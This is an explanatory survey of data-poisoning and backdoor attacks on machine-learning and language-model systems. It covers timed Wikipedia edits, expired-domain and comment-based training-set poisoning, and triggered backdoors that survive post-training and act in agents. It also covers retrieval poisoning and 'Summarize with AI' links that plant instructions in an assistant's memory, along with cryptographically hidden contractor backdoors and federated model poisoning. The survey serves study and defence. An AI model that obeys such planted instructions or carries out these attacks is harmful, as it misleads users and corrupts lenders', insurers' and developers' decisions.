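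### Leverage or manipulation

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". Gig workers often face low pay and irregular hours under algorithms they can't negotiate with, and one worker's data is too small a share to matter. On this view, coordinating data is something like joining a union. Vincent and colleagues go further and treat data as labour. Large technology companies depend on the public's clicks, ratings and posts, so people who withhold or change them are using bargaining power they already have. Their "data strikes", in which users delete their data or stop supplying it, involve no false statements, and neither do some protests that plant text on the open web.

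The résumé experiment shows why others might object. Hardt and colleagues measured success by adding the mark to every test résumé, whether or not its author had the skill. A client who hires a database administrator through the platform could therefore get someone who has never managed a database. If the platform ranks its workers, each one who moves up pushes someone else down, quite possibly a freelancer under the same pressures who hadn't heard about the mark. A few bad matches would hurt the platform less than the client or the displaced freelancer.

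How much outsiders lose depends on the case. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies fans who promote songs by reordering their playlists. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, measured the effects on the platform, other artists and listeners outside the collective, and found that their recommendations were largely preserved. Adding one more song to a long list does little harm to other people. Outsiders could lose more when an algorithm decides who gets a job or a loan, because there may be only one to give.

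The technique also works for people with no grievance. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* warns that someone who controls many playlists could use it for private gain, and that popular artists could use it to become even more popular. In Hardt and colleagues' account of how collectives form, if joining has a cost *c* and people who stay out still get a share *γ* of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only once success exceeds *c*/(1 − *γ*). With a cost of 0.2 and a share of one half, that threshold is 0.4. Until the collective reaches it, somebody has to pay people to take part, and a staffing agency with clients to place might do so.

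*Test-Time Collective Action* limits its case to users who want the same quality of service that others already receive. This is a useful test, although it does not settle every dispute. Workers whose real skills the model keeps missing and creditworthy applicants whom a bank wrongly refuses would pass it. A freelancer who uses the dash to claim a skill and the agency that paid for the campaign would fail.

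## Planting text for language models to learn or retrieve

The broker in the loan example needed a clerk's help to add forged repayments because the lender's archive holds only its own loans. Outsiders can influence language models more easily because developers train them largely on text copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. Many systems built on these models also look up documents before they answer.

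Suppose the lender gives its loan officers an assistant built on a language model. The assistant summarises each application, looks up the applicant's line of business and suggests whether to approve the loan. An insurer might use a similar system to check whether a repair or treatment is standard practice, and an employer might use one to sort job applications. The broker can't edit the lender's archive, but can publish articles claiming that people in the small group are unusually reliable borrowers. If the model learned from those articles, or the assistant finds them while answering an officer's question, the officer may approve a loan that the credit model would have refused. The lender would struggle to check whether the language model learned from the articles, because another company trained it and may not disclose the training data.

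### Getting text into the training data

By 2023, researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data can do, and most assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines that assumption and describes two ways an outsider could do it.

One way is to buy expired domain names. Some collections of captioned pictures are too large, or legally too risky, to hand out as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and decide what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million pictures.

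Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of the collection, then used it to train a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Another version made a safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. A company might use this version to get a rival's product photos blocked.

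The other way matters more for language models because it targets Wikipedia, which most of their developers use. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live pages and offers periodic snapshots instead. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever text an article contained when it was copied. The copying followed a published schedule and a fixed order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and make a false edit shortly before. The estimate was precise to roughly an hour, and about 32% of corrections took longer than that. Under cautious assumptions, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% in the other languages studied.

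Carlini and colleagues calculated those percentages from past edits and made no edits themselves. Nobody is likely to reach those percentages, since Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive accounts. But an interested party may care about only one or two articles, and an obscure article attracts fewer editors who would notice a change.

Both routes are still partly open. After the warning, six of the picture collections began to publish hashes, short codes computed from each file that stop matching if the file changes. The most popular download program can now check them, but three large collections released later had no hashes. Users also have a reason to leave the check off, because it discards pictures that website owners have innocently resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched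 their original hashes.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. The Wikimedia researchers they contacted acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either change. It also reports no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison the two picture collections it checked. The one suspicious domain in the first collection belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

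A later study looks at a cheaper method, which is to post comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in training sets. They inserted comments into stored copies of the pages, so they posted nothing online, and then ran the copies through the usual steps for preparing training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training set is therefore

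0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, assuming every site accepted them. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more text than Wikipedia contributes to a typical training set, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that share.

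Planting text in advertisements, which also let outsiders put words on other people's pages, did not work because the plain text that the crawler keeps does not include their content.

### How many documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier work had measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack required a fixed percentage, larger models would be much harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. The study tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or their number.

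The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, except for some of the smaller ones, which received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

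Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's writing, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both. The 250 documents used for the larger model contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

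Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. It probably also helps the attacker that ordinary text never contains the trigger and so, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, doesn't contradict the poison. An interested party who wants a model to praise one company over another has a harder task, because customers, journalists and rivals have also written about both. The number of poisoned documents needed would probably rise with the amount of honest text on the subject, though the study did not test this.

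The results have other limits. Producing gibberish does little harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and commercial developers train much larger ones. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The success of backdoors planted during the later, curated stage of training also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in web text would survive that stage.

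### Whether the effect survives later training

Developers build a chatbot in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web. In post-training, developers train it on selected conversations and on people's preferences between answers, so that it becomes helpful and refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders can publish text on the web but can rarely get text into the post-training data, so any claim they plant has to survive post-training.

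Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean data. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it reveal confidential instructions from its operator, and a third made it favour a chosen product or repeat a false fact. Post-training removed the effect of the fourth, which was meant to make the model obey harmful requests.

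The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is about a million tokens, roughly twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two studies are fairly consistent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might want such a backdoor, because placing the trigger on its own pages could stop chatbots from using them.

The attack on product preferences is the most useful to an interested party, and it needs no trigger. The poisoned documents were conversations in which a user asks, for example, whether HP or Epson printers are more reliable, and always gets the same answer. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the chosen products and the false facts more often than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues note that companies have a financial interest in making chatbots recommend their products. But they tested this attack only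 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in the 250 documents.

Graf and colleagues repeated this experiment with less conspicuous text, including plain statements without speaker labels. They wrote claims favouring one company in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna, and tested poisoning rates between 0.001% and 0.1%. Pretrained models of all sizes picked up the bias, but post-training removed more of it from the larger ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

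Both studies measured preference by checking to which of two prepared sentences the model assigned a higher probability, whereas a user would normally ask an open question. When Hillel and colleagues planted false claims through users' votes, the claims mostly disappeared from open-ended answers, so the two-sentence tests may also exaggerate the effect a user would see.

Backdoors in agents, by contrast, worked more often in larger models. An agent is a system that lets a language model act, for instance by running commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the pretraining data that linked a trigger to a command of the attacker's choice, then tested the models after clean post-training had turned them into agents. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1%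 of test requests when the model had 600 million parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Without the trigger it almost never gave the command, and the poisoned models scored no worse than clean ones on ordinary tasks.

Those percentages are for a trigger that could occur naturally in the user's own files. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent, the largest model gave the command on only 10.5% of requests. With the same trigger and 2,500 documents, the figure fell to 1.4% in a single run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models, so more complicated behaviour seems to need much more poison.

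It isn't clear why one kind of poison works less well on larger models while another works better. Post-training consists of ordinary questions and answers, which may well affect how a model compares companies but contain nothing about a secret trigger. The studies are also hard to compare because their training runs ended at different points. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

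None of the 2026 experiments used a model larger than 4 billion parameters, so they don't extend Souly and colleagues' result to bigger systems. They do give reason to doubt that post-training removes behaviour planted earlier. An insurer's AI agent with authority to approve payments would be a tempting target, but Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command. It is still unknown whether an attacker could plant subtler behaviour, such as leniency towards one repair firm's invoices.

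### Planting a document for the model to look up

Text planted for training may take a year or more to have any effect, and the attacker can't be sure a developer will use it. A document that an assistant looks up can work as soon as the system finds it. Giving a model retrieved documents to use in its answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it is common because it lets the model use recent or private documents without retraining.

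A typical system cuts its documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a loan officer asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and picks the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's list. It gives those passages and the question to the language model, which uses them to write an answer.

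A planted document therefore has to be close enough to the expected question for the system to pick it, and its content has to lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. If *r* is the chance that the system picks the document and *a* is the chance that the model then adopts its claim, the attack succeeds with probability *r* × *a*. For example, a broker who expects officers to ask whether a certain trade is risky could write an article that discusses exactly this question and answers it confidently. Suppose the system picks the article 80% of the time and the model then adopts its claim half of the time. The broker would get the desired answer in 40% of cases.

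A retrieval system gives the model only the few passages closest to the question. If it uses five, a planted article among them makes up a fifth of what the model reads on the subject, whereas in pretraining it would be one of billions. Planting therefore works better on questions that few people have written about. An article praising a small local trade may be the only one the system finds, while an article claiming that smoking is harmless would compete with a great deal of better evidence.

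Retrieval poisoning does not change the model, so it falls outside the strict meaning of data poisoning. It also differs from evasion, in which an applicant changes the input under review, because a planted document can affect any user who asks a similar question. It is easier to undo than poison in a training set, since removing the document ends the attack. An auditor can also see which passages the system used, if the system keeps a record of them.

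Planted text can be true. A trade association may publish a favourable but accurate report on its members' finances, hoping that AI assistants will retrieve it, which is ordinary lobbying. It becomes deceptive if the association hides who wrote the report, or publishes it under several names so that it appears to come from several independent sources.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

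Many assistants also keep notes about their users, such as their preferences and current projects, and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add favourable notes about themselves to those an assistant keeps, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant obeys, it stores the instruction as though it were the user's own preference. Weeks later, the user may ask for advice and get an answer that favours the company, with no reason to connect it to the button.

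Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Several had probably used ready-made tools advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This is some of the best evidence that interested parties already try to bias AI advice for commercial gain, but Microsoft did not measure how often an assistant's later advice changed or whether anyone bought something as a result. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its examples of ruined investors and misled parents are hypothetical, and it sells both an assistant and the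 security products it recommends for finding such links. However, the count of 50 requests covers only links in email, so it may leave out buttons that appear only on websites.

A poisoned note affects a single user, which limits the damage but makes the note hard to notice. If a loan officer's assistant has stored an instruction to trust a particular broker's figures, colleagues who ask the same question will get a different answer, and testing the model itself will not reveal the problem. To find the instruction, the lender would have to inspect that officer's saved notes.

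A visitor who clicks the button wants a summary, but the company uses the click to give an instruction in the visitor's name. This is a small deception of the same kind as Practice Fusion's alert, which presented a drug company's sales aim to doctors as clinical advice. The companies might reply that they are only asking for a favour, as a shop does when it asks customers to leave a good review, but the shop asks its customers openly.

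### The Pravda network

The most discussed political case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news. Some observers claim that its operators publish this material so that chatbots will learn or cite it. Others reply that chatbots cite these sites mainly where better sources are missing.

The two explanations are compatible. A campaign could be deliberate and still succeed only on subjects that reliable publishers have ignored, where planted text has the least competition. A site that publishes enormous amounts of material for other reasons would also sometimes be the only match for an unusual question. A chatbot's citations therefore can't establish what the operators intended.

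A chatbot that searches the web can cite a site it never learned from, so a citation doesn't show that the material has entered the model's training data. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask the same questions with search switched off. The remedies also differ, because a developer can exclude a site from search results in a day but would have to retrain a model that had learned from it.

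The sceptics' point is not very reassuring when it comes to loans and insurance claims. Few people write about a small company's reliability or the normal price of an unusual repair, so an interested party could easily become the main source on either.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data because they object to AI companies using their work without permission. Nightshade, a program for artists, makes slight changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations. Poison Fountain does something similar with text and code. Participating sites give crawlers (programs that copy web pages) material that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. Other protesters run "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

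*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools such as Nightshade, which alters pictures to corrupt image generators trained on them, and the online communities that discuss these tools. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. In its makers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures corrupted the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a given request. Later research found that protections of this kind weaken when developers adapt their training or simply enlarge the pictures first. The download count measures interest, not how many altered pictures reached a training set or whether a commercial generator got worse.

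Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found that 66.5% contained invented facts, faulty logic or misused functions. They then ran the code through a public set of filters that developers use to prepare training data, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. The filters mostly check format, so wrong code can pass if it is tidy. Only 16.4% of pages from one tarpit passed at first, but a trivial change of punctuation raised this to 91.9%.

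Common Crawl already holds 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools, and one tarpit page turned up in FineWeb, a published training set. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but those all paired the same trigger with the same response. The protesters' documents contain unrelated errors with no common target, so they are more likely to act as noise in training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the material into training data but did not measure harm to any deployed model.

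The protesters' aims also differ from the broker's. Most want to penalise unauthorised copying, which is closer to an availability attack than to a bid for better treatment. They are usually open about what they are doing. An artist who alters pictures on a personal website can argue that only people who take them without asking will suffer. The argument is weaker for false text and code, because the person who relies on a faulty answer may have had nothing to do with the copying.

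Poisoning is a minor part of this movement, accounting for 4.6% of the actions that people in the most committed communities discussed or reported. Refusing access is much more common, and by July 2025 more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking involves no false statements, but it could help less scrupulous publishers, because planted text will have less competition if careful sources withhold their pages while companies and propagandists keep theirs open.

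## Tampering with training code, supplied models and shared training

Someone who builds a model, or supplies part of it, can change its decisions without falsifying any records. This leaves no forged loans or flipped labels in the archive for an investigator to find. Suppose the lender from the loan example sends its archive to an outside contractor, which trains the model and returns the model to the lender. The lender tests it on loans it didn't share with the contractor, finds it accurate and starts using it. A broker who wants certain applications approved could pay the contractor to tamper with the model, without involving the lender's staff.

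### A contractor with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with almost the same case. A bank hires a company to train a loan model, and the company builds in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the loan amount. The company can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service.

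In their definition, an honest training program returns a model *h*, and a dishonest one returns a model *h̃* together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any application *x* into a slightly different application *x*′ that gets the opposite decision from *h̃*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell *h̃* from *h*, where "efficient" excludes methods that take impossibly long, such as trying every key. In the black-box version, the inspector can only submit applications and see the decisions. In the white-box version, the inspector can also read every parameter of the model.

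Their first construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that a software update really comes from its maker. A private key produces a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't produce one. The contractor treats one part of the application, *m*, as the message and another part, *z*, as the place for a signature. It then adds a signature checker to the model:

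*h̃*(*m*, *z*) = the decision the contractor wants, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*; otherwise *h*(*m*, *z*).

An inspector who submits a million applications will get the honest model's decision every time, because finding an exception would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on this assumption, although nobody has proved it.

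Each signature is valid for only one message, so a client who buys one altered application can't use it to work out how to alter another. This property, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, lets a corrupt contractor charge every client separately.

However, an inspector who reads the model might notice the checker, even without being able to trigger it. The second construction avoids this by tampering only with random numbers. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces models of the form

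*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)).

Here *x* is the application written as a list of numbers, and a positive sum means approval. The program draws the lists *gᵢ* and the shifts *bᵢ* at random, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest contractor runs the agreed program on the agreed data, but draws the *gᵢ* with a hidden pattern that makes every product *gᵢ*·*k* close to a whole number plus one half, where *k* is a secret key. Adding *k* to *x* therefore shifts each cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

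Telling these numbers from properly random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. However, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*, so the first client could start a service to compete with the contractor.

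### Limits of the proof

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors can exist, but this is not evidence that anyone has sold one. Their white-box results cover simple networks with one layer of random features. Most neural networks start from random numbers but adjust them during training, which might destroy a hidden pattern. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive training, and whether a single backdoor could be both invisible to white-box inspection and non-replicable.

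The application also needs enough room for the secret. A typical digital signature takes several hundred bits. A loan amount between $1,000 and $100,000, written to the cent, has about ten million possible values, so it can hold about 23 bits. A short form therefore couldn't hold a signature, but a form with free text or scanned documents could. The contractor could use a shorter code on the short form, but other people would then be more likely to enter it by accident.

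The proof concerns only what an inspector can learn from the model. Payments and messages between the contractor and its clients would still be evidence, as Practice Fusion's emails were. A run of defaults among approved applicants might lead the lender to look for such evidence.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoned records can't hide a backdoor as well as a contractor can. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs trigger the backdoor, and the model can learn the rule only from the labels of poisoned records. If training on 1,000 such records makes the model follow the rule, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that follows it too. If no efficient program can learn the rule from examples, poisoning can't teach it to the model either. A contractor avoids this problem by putting the secret into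 the random numbers or the parameters.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the argument assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. A lender that suspects nothing has none, so the result is more useful for an investigation after a scandal than for a routine inspection.

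### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A lender that can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to do this. One is to require a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed program, though the lender would also have to supply or verify the random numbers. This works if the contractor provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the lender hired the contractor for its expertise and so can't specify the program itself.

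The lender could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. But any neural network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it makes the same decisions but the usual training method no longer changes it. A contractor could deliver this rewritten version.

The third possibility is to make many copies of each application, add random noise to each, and average the model's decisions. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the application by less than the noise does. More noise protects against larger triggers, but also makes decisions on applications without a trigger worse.

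*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further weakness. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model's decisions on every application close to a chosen one, so that all the noisy copies give the wrong answer. The paper gives the example of a tax agency whose contractor adds a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass and a blacklist of people who are likely to be audited. The people on these lists don't have to put a trigger into their tax returns.

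Their alternative is to avoid relying on the model's answer about the case in question. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face (where 9 + 5 = 2), but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of the two results, in which *u* cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new values of *u* and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

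The same approach works for a loan model if the true risk follows a straight-line formula. The lender invents two applicants on a straight line with the real one, the second twice as far away as the first. If the model scores them at 23% and 26%, the real applicant's score should be 20% (2 × 23 − 26). A backdoor that gives the real application a score of 2% has no effect, because the lender never submits that application to the model. The invented applicants are random, so a model that is accurate on most applications will usually score them correctly. The lender repeats the calculation with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

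The basic version of this method needs a very accurate model, because errors in the two scores grow when the lender extends the line, and they grow faster when the model has more features. With 50 features, the model must be within 0.001 points of the true formula on nearly all applications to get a score right to within one percentage point. A second version tolerates larger errors if the noise in real outcomes is harmless. Another method in the paper covers shallow decision trees, but it assumes that every combination of yes-or-no entries is equally common, which is not true of loan applicants.

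All the guarantees depend on the true outcomes following a simple pattern that the attacker can't influence. The Lending Club data suggested that loan records may not be that simple. A lender that knew the risk was nearly linear could also train a simple model itself. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that this kind of defence might one day work in practice.

### Changing the training program

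A lender that trains its own model still depends on software that other people wrote. Anyone who can edit the training program, or a library it uses, can alter what the model learns.

In the attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe, the attacker changes the part of the program that computes the loss, the penalty for wrong estimates. While the model trains, the altered code takes some of the genuine records, makes temporary copies that contain a trigger, and gives them the label the attacker wants. It then computes two penalties and combines them:

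*L* = *a* × *L*(main) + *b* × *L*(backdoor).

The main penalty is the ordinary training penalty, and the backdoor penalty measures how often the model fails to give the attacker's chosen answer on the triggered copies. The code sets the weights *a* and *b* so that the model does well on both tasks. The false records exist only in the computer's memory during training, so an auditor who later examines the archive will not find them.

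Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker can't change the training data, watch the code run or see the finished model. A programmer who contributes to a widely used library could affect companies he has never dealt with. Some of these backdoors don't require anyone to alter the input at decision time. In lending, for example, the trigger might be the name of a particular employer, which applicants already put on the form. That employer's staff would then be approved for loans without knowing why.

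*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) explains that the attack depends on programmers often lacking tests that would show whether machine-learning code is correct. The ordinary loss still falls during training, as they expect. Someone who compared the code with an earlier version and read the changes would see the extra lines.

The order in which a program reads its records can also matter, as *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) discusses. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts the model after each record or small batch, so the most recent records can have more influence than earlier ones.

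In the small group of 50 loans with 10 defaults, suppose the program starts with an estimate of 20% and, after each loan, moves it 5% of the way towards 100% if the borrower defaulted or towards zero if the borrower repaid. If it processes the ten defaults first and then the 40 repaid loans, it ends with an estimate of 6.7%. In the opposite order, it ends with 41.7%. A random order gives 20% on average. The records and labels are identical each time, but only the first order gets the broker's clients below the 12% threshold. Careful training limits the effect of order by using smaller steps. If the program moves only 0.5% of the way after each loan, the two orders give 19.6% and 20.5%.

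An insider could also exploit the random numbers used in training, which is simpler than the method Goldwasser and colleagues analysed. Programs usually generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and different seeds can produce slightly different models. The insider could privately train a hundred models from different seeds and submit the one most favourable to the broker's clients, and its seed would look as arbitrary as any other. This could work only for a group already close to the threshold, because changing the seed rarely changes a good model much.

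A model's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations, as distinct from the parameters it learns in training. A designer could include a path from input to output that has no trainable parameters and reacts only to a chosen pattern. Retraining the model on clean records would leave that path intact. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, so one could sit inside a larger network without making it deeper.

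Finally, engineers often use a compiler to translate a finished model into instructions for a particular processor. A tampered compiler could add the hidden behaviour during translation. The data, the training code and the saved model would all be clean, so tests of the saved model would correctly find nothing wrong. The lender would have to test the translated version to detect the tampering.

| Point of attack | Access needed | Checks it avoids |
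|---|---|---|
| Loss computation | Permission to edit the training code or a library it uses | Inspection of stored records and labels |
| Order of examples | Control of the program that feeds records into training | Any check of the records' contents |
| Random numbers | Control of the generator or choice of the seed | Checks of the data, and proof that the agreed program ran |
| Architecture | A role in designing the model, or in publishing a design that others copy | Checks of the data, and retraining on clean records |
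| Compiler | Control of the compiler or the machine that runs it | Checks of the data, the training code and the saved model |

Most of these methods require technical skill and access that a broker lacks. A programmer at the lender or the vendor may have both, but could also make a cruder change, such as adding a line that subtracts ten points from certain scores. The subtler methods are worth the effort mainly when someone will read the code that computes the scores.

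### Models that inherit a backdoor

Few companies train large models from scratch. Most download a base model someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own, much smaller set of records. Suppose the lender uses a downloaded language model to read the written part of each application. The base model, *f*, turns the text into a list of features, and the lender trains only a final step, *g*, that turns the features into a score, so the score for a text *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)).

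If the supplier has trained *f* to give any text containing the trigger the same features as a text from an excellent applicant, *x*\*, then

*g*(*f*(*x* with trigger)) = *g*(*f*(*x*\*)).

This is true for every *g*, so the lender's own training can't remove the backdoor. The better *g* is at recognising excellent applicants, the more reliably the trigger works. The supplier doesn't need to know anything about the lender's records or even that the lender exists.

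If the lender fine-tunes the whole model, *f* also changes, but the lender's records don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly correct the backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, backdoors in language models faded only slowly or often survived further clean training.

The risk of altered behaviour is separate from the more familiar risk that a downloaded model contains malware. Some model file formats can include code that runs when someone opens the file. Such code might steal passwords or use the lender's computers for the attacker's own work, while the model scores loans as before. A malware scanner looks for harmful code, so it may find this, but it would find nothing in a file that contains only numbers, even if those numbers make the model approve every application with the trigger. A software package can do both kinds of harm,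 since its code could also alter the loss during training.

An interested party who gets into the lender's network through an infected package could then edit labels or replace the model. Investigators who find such a package therefore have to remove it and also check any models trained or stored on the same machines.

### Training a model together

Organisations sometimes build a model together. Banks, for example, would detect fraud better if they could learn from one another's cases, but privacy law and competition discourage them from sharing customers' records. In federated learning, each bank keeps its records and trains a copy of the shared model on them. It sends a central server only the resulting changes to the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates and sends out the new model for another round of training.

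The usual way to combine updates is an average weighted by the amount of data each member has:

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + Σ (*nᵢ*/*n*) *uᵢ*,

where *uᵢ* is the update from bank *i*, *nᵢ* is its number of records and *n* is the total. The server never sees the records, so it can't check them for forgeries. A dishonest bank doesn't need forgeries anyway, because it can send any update it likes. This is model poisoning.

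Suppose ten banks of equal size share a fraud model that scores each type of payment, and they block payments that score 12% or more. One type scores 20%, which is accurate, so the nine honest banks propose no change. The tenth bank earns large fees from a client who makes such payments, and wants to lower the score to 11%. Its update counts for only a tenth of the average, so it must send an update of −90 points to lower the score by 9. In general, an attacker must multiply the desired change by *n*/*nᵢ* and also cancel whatever the honest members propose.

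An update of −90 would take the score to −70%, which is impossible, and the server could easily reject it. Real models have thousands or millions of parameters without such obvious limits, but the server can still cap the size of each update. Suppose it allows at most 2 points per round. The dishonest bank can then lower the score by only 0.2 points in the first round, and the honest banks start to push it back up. If each of them proposes to move the score halfway back to 20%, it settles where the two forces balance:

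9 × ½ × (20 − *s*) = 2, so *s* ≈ 19.6%.

The bank can continue for years without getting the payments through. But if only one honest bank handles this type of payment, the score settles at 16%. If no other bank handles it, nothing counteracts the tampering, and the score drops below 12% in the 41st round. Rare cases are easier to poison in shared training, as they are in a training archive.

Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is in practice. The reading list of *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, includes one paper called "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" and another whose title includes "Yes, you really can". *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) critically evaluates poisoning attacks on federated systems in production rather than in laboratory simulations.

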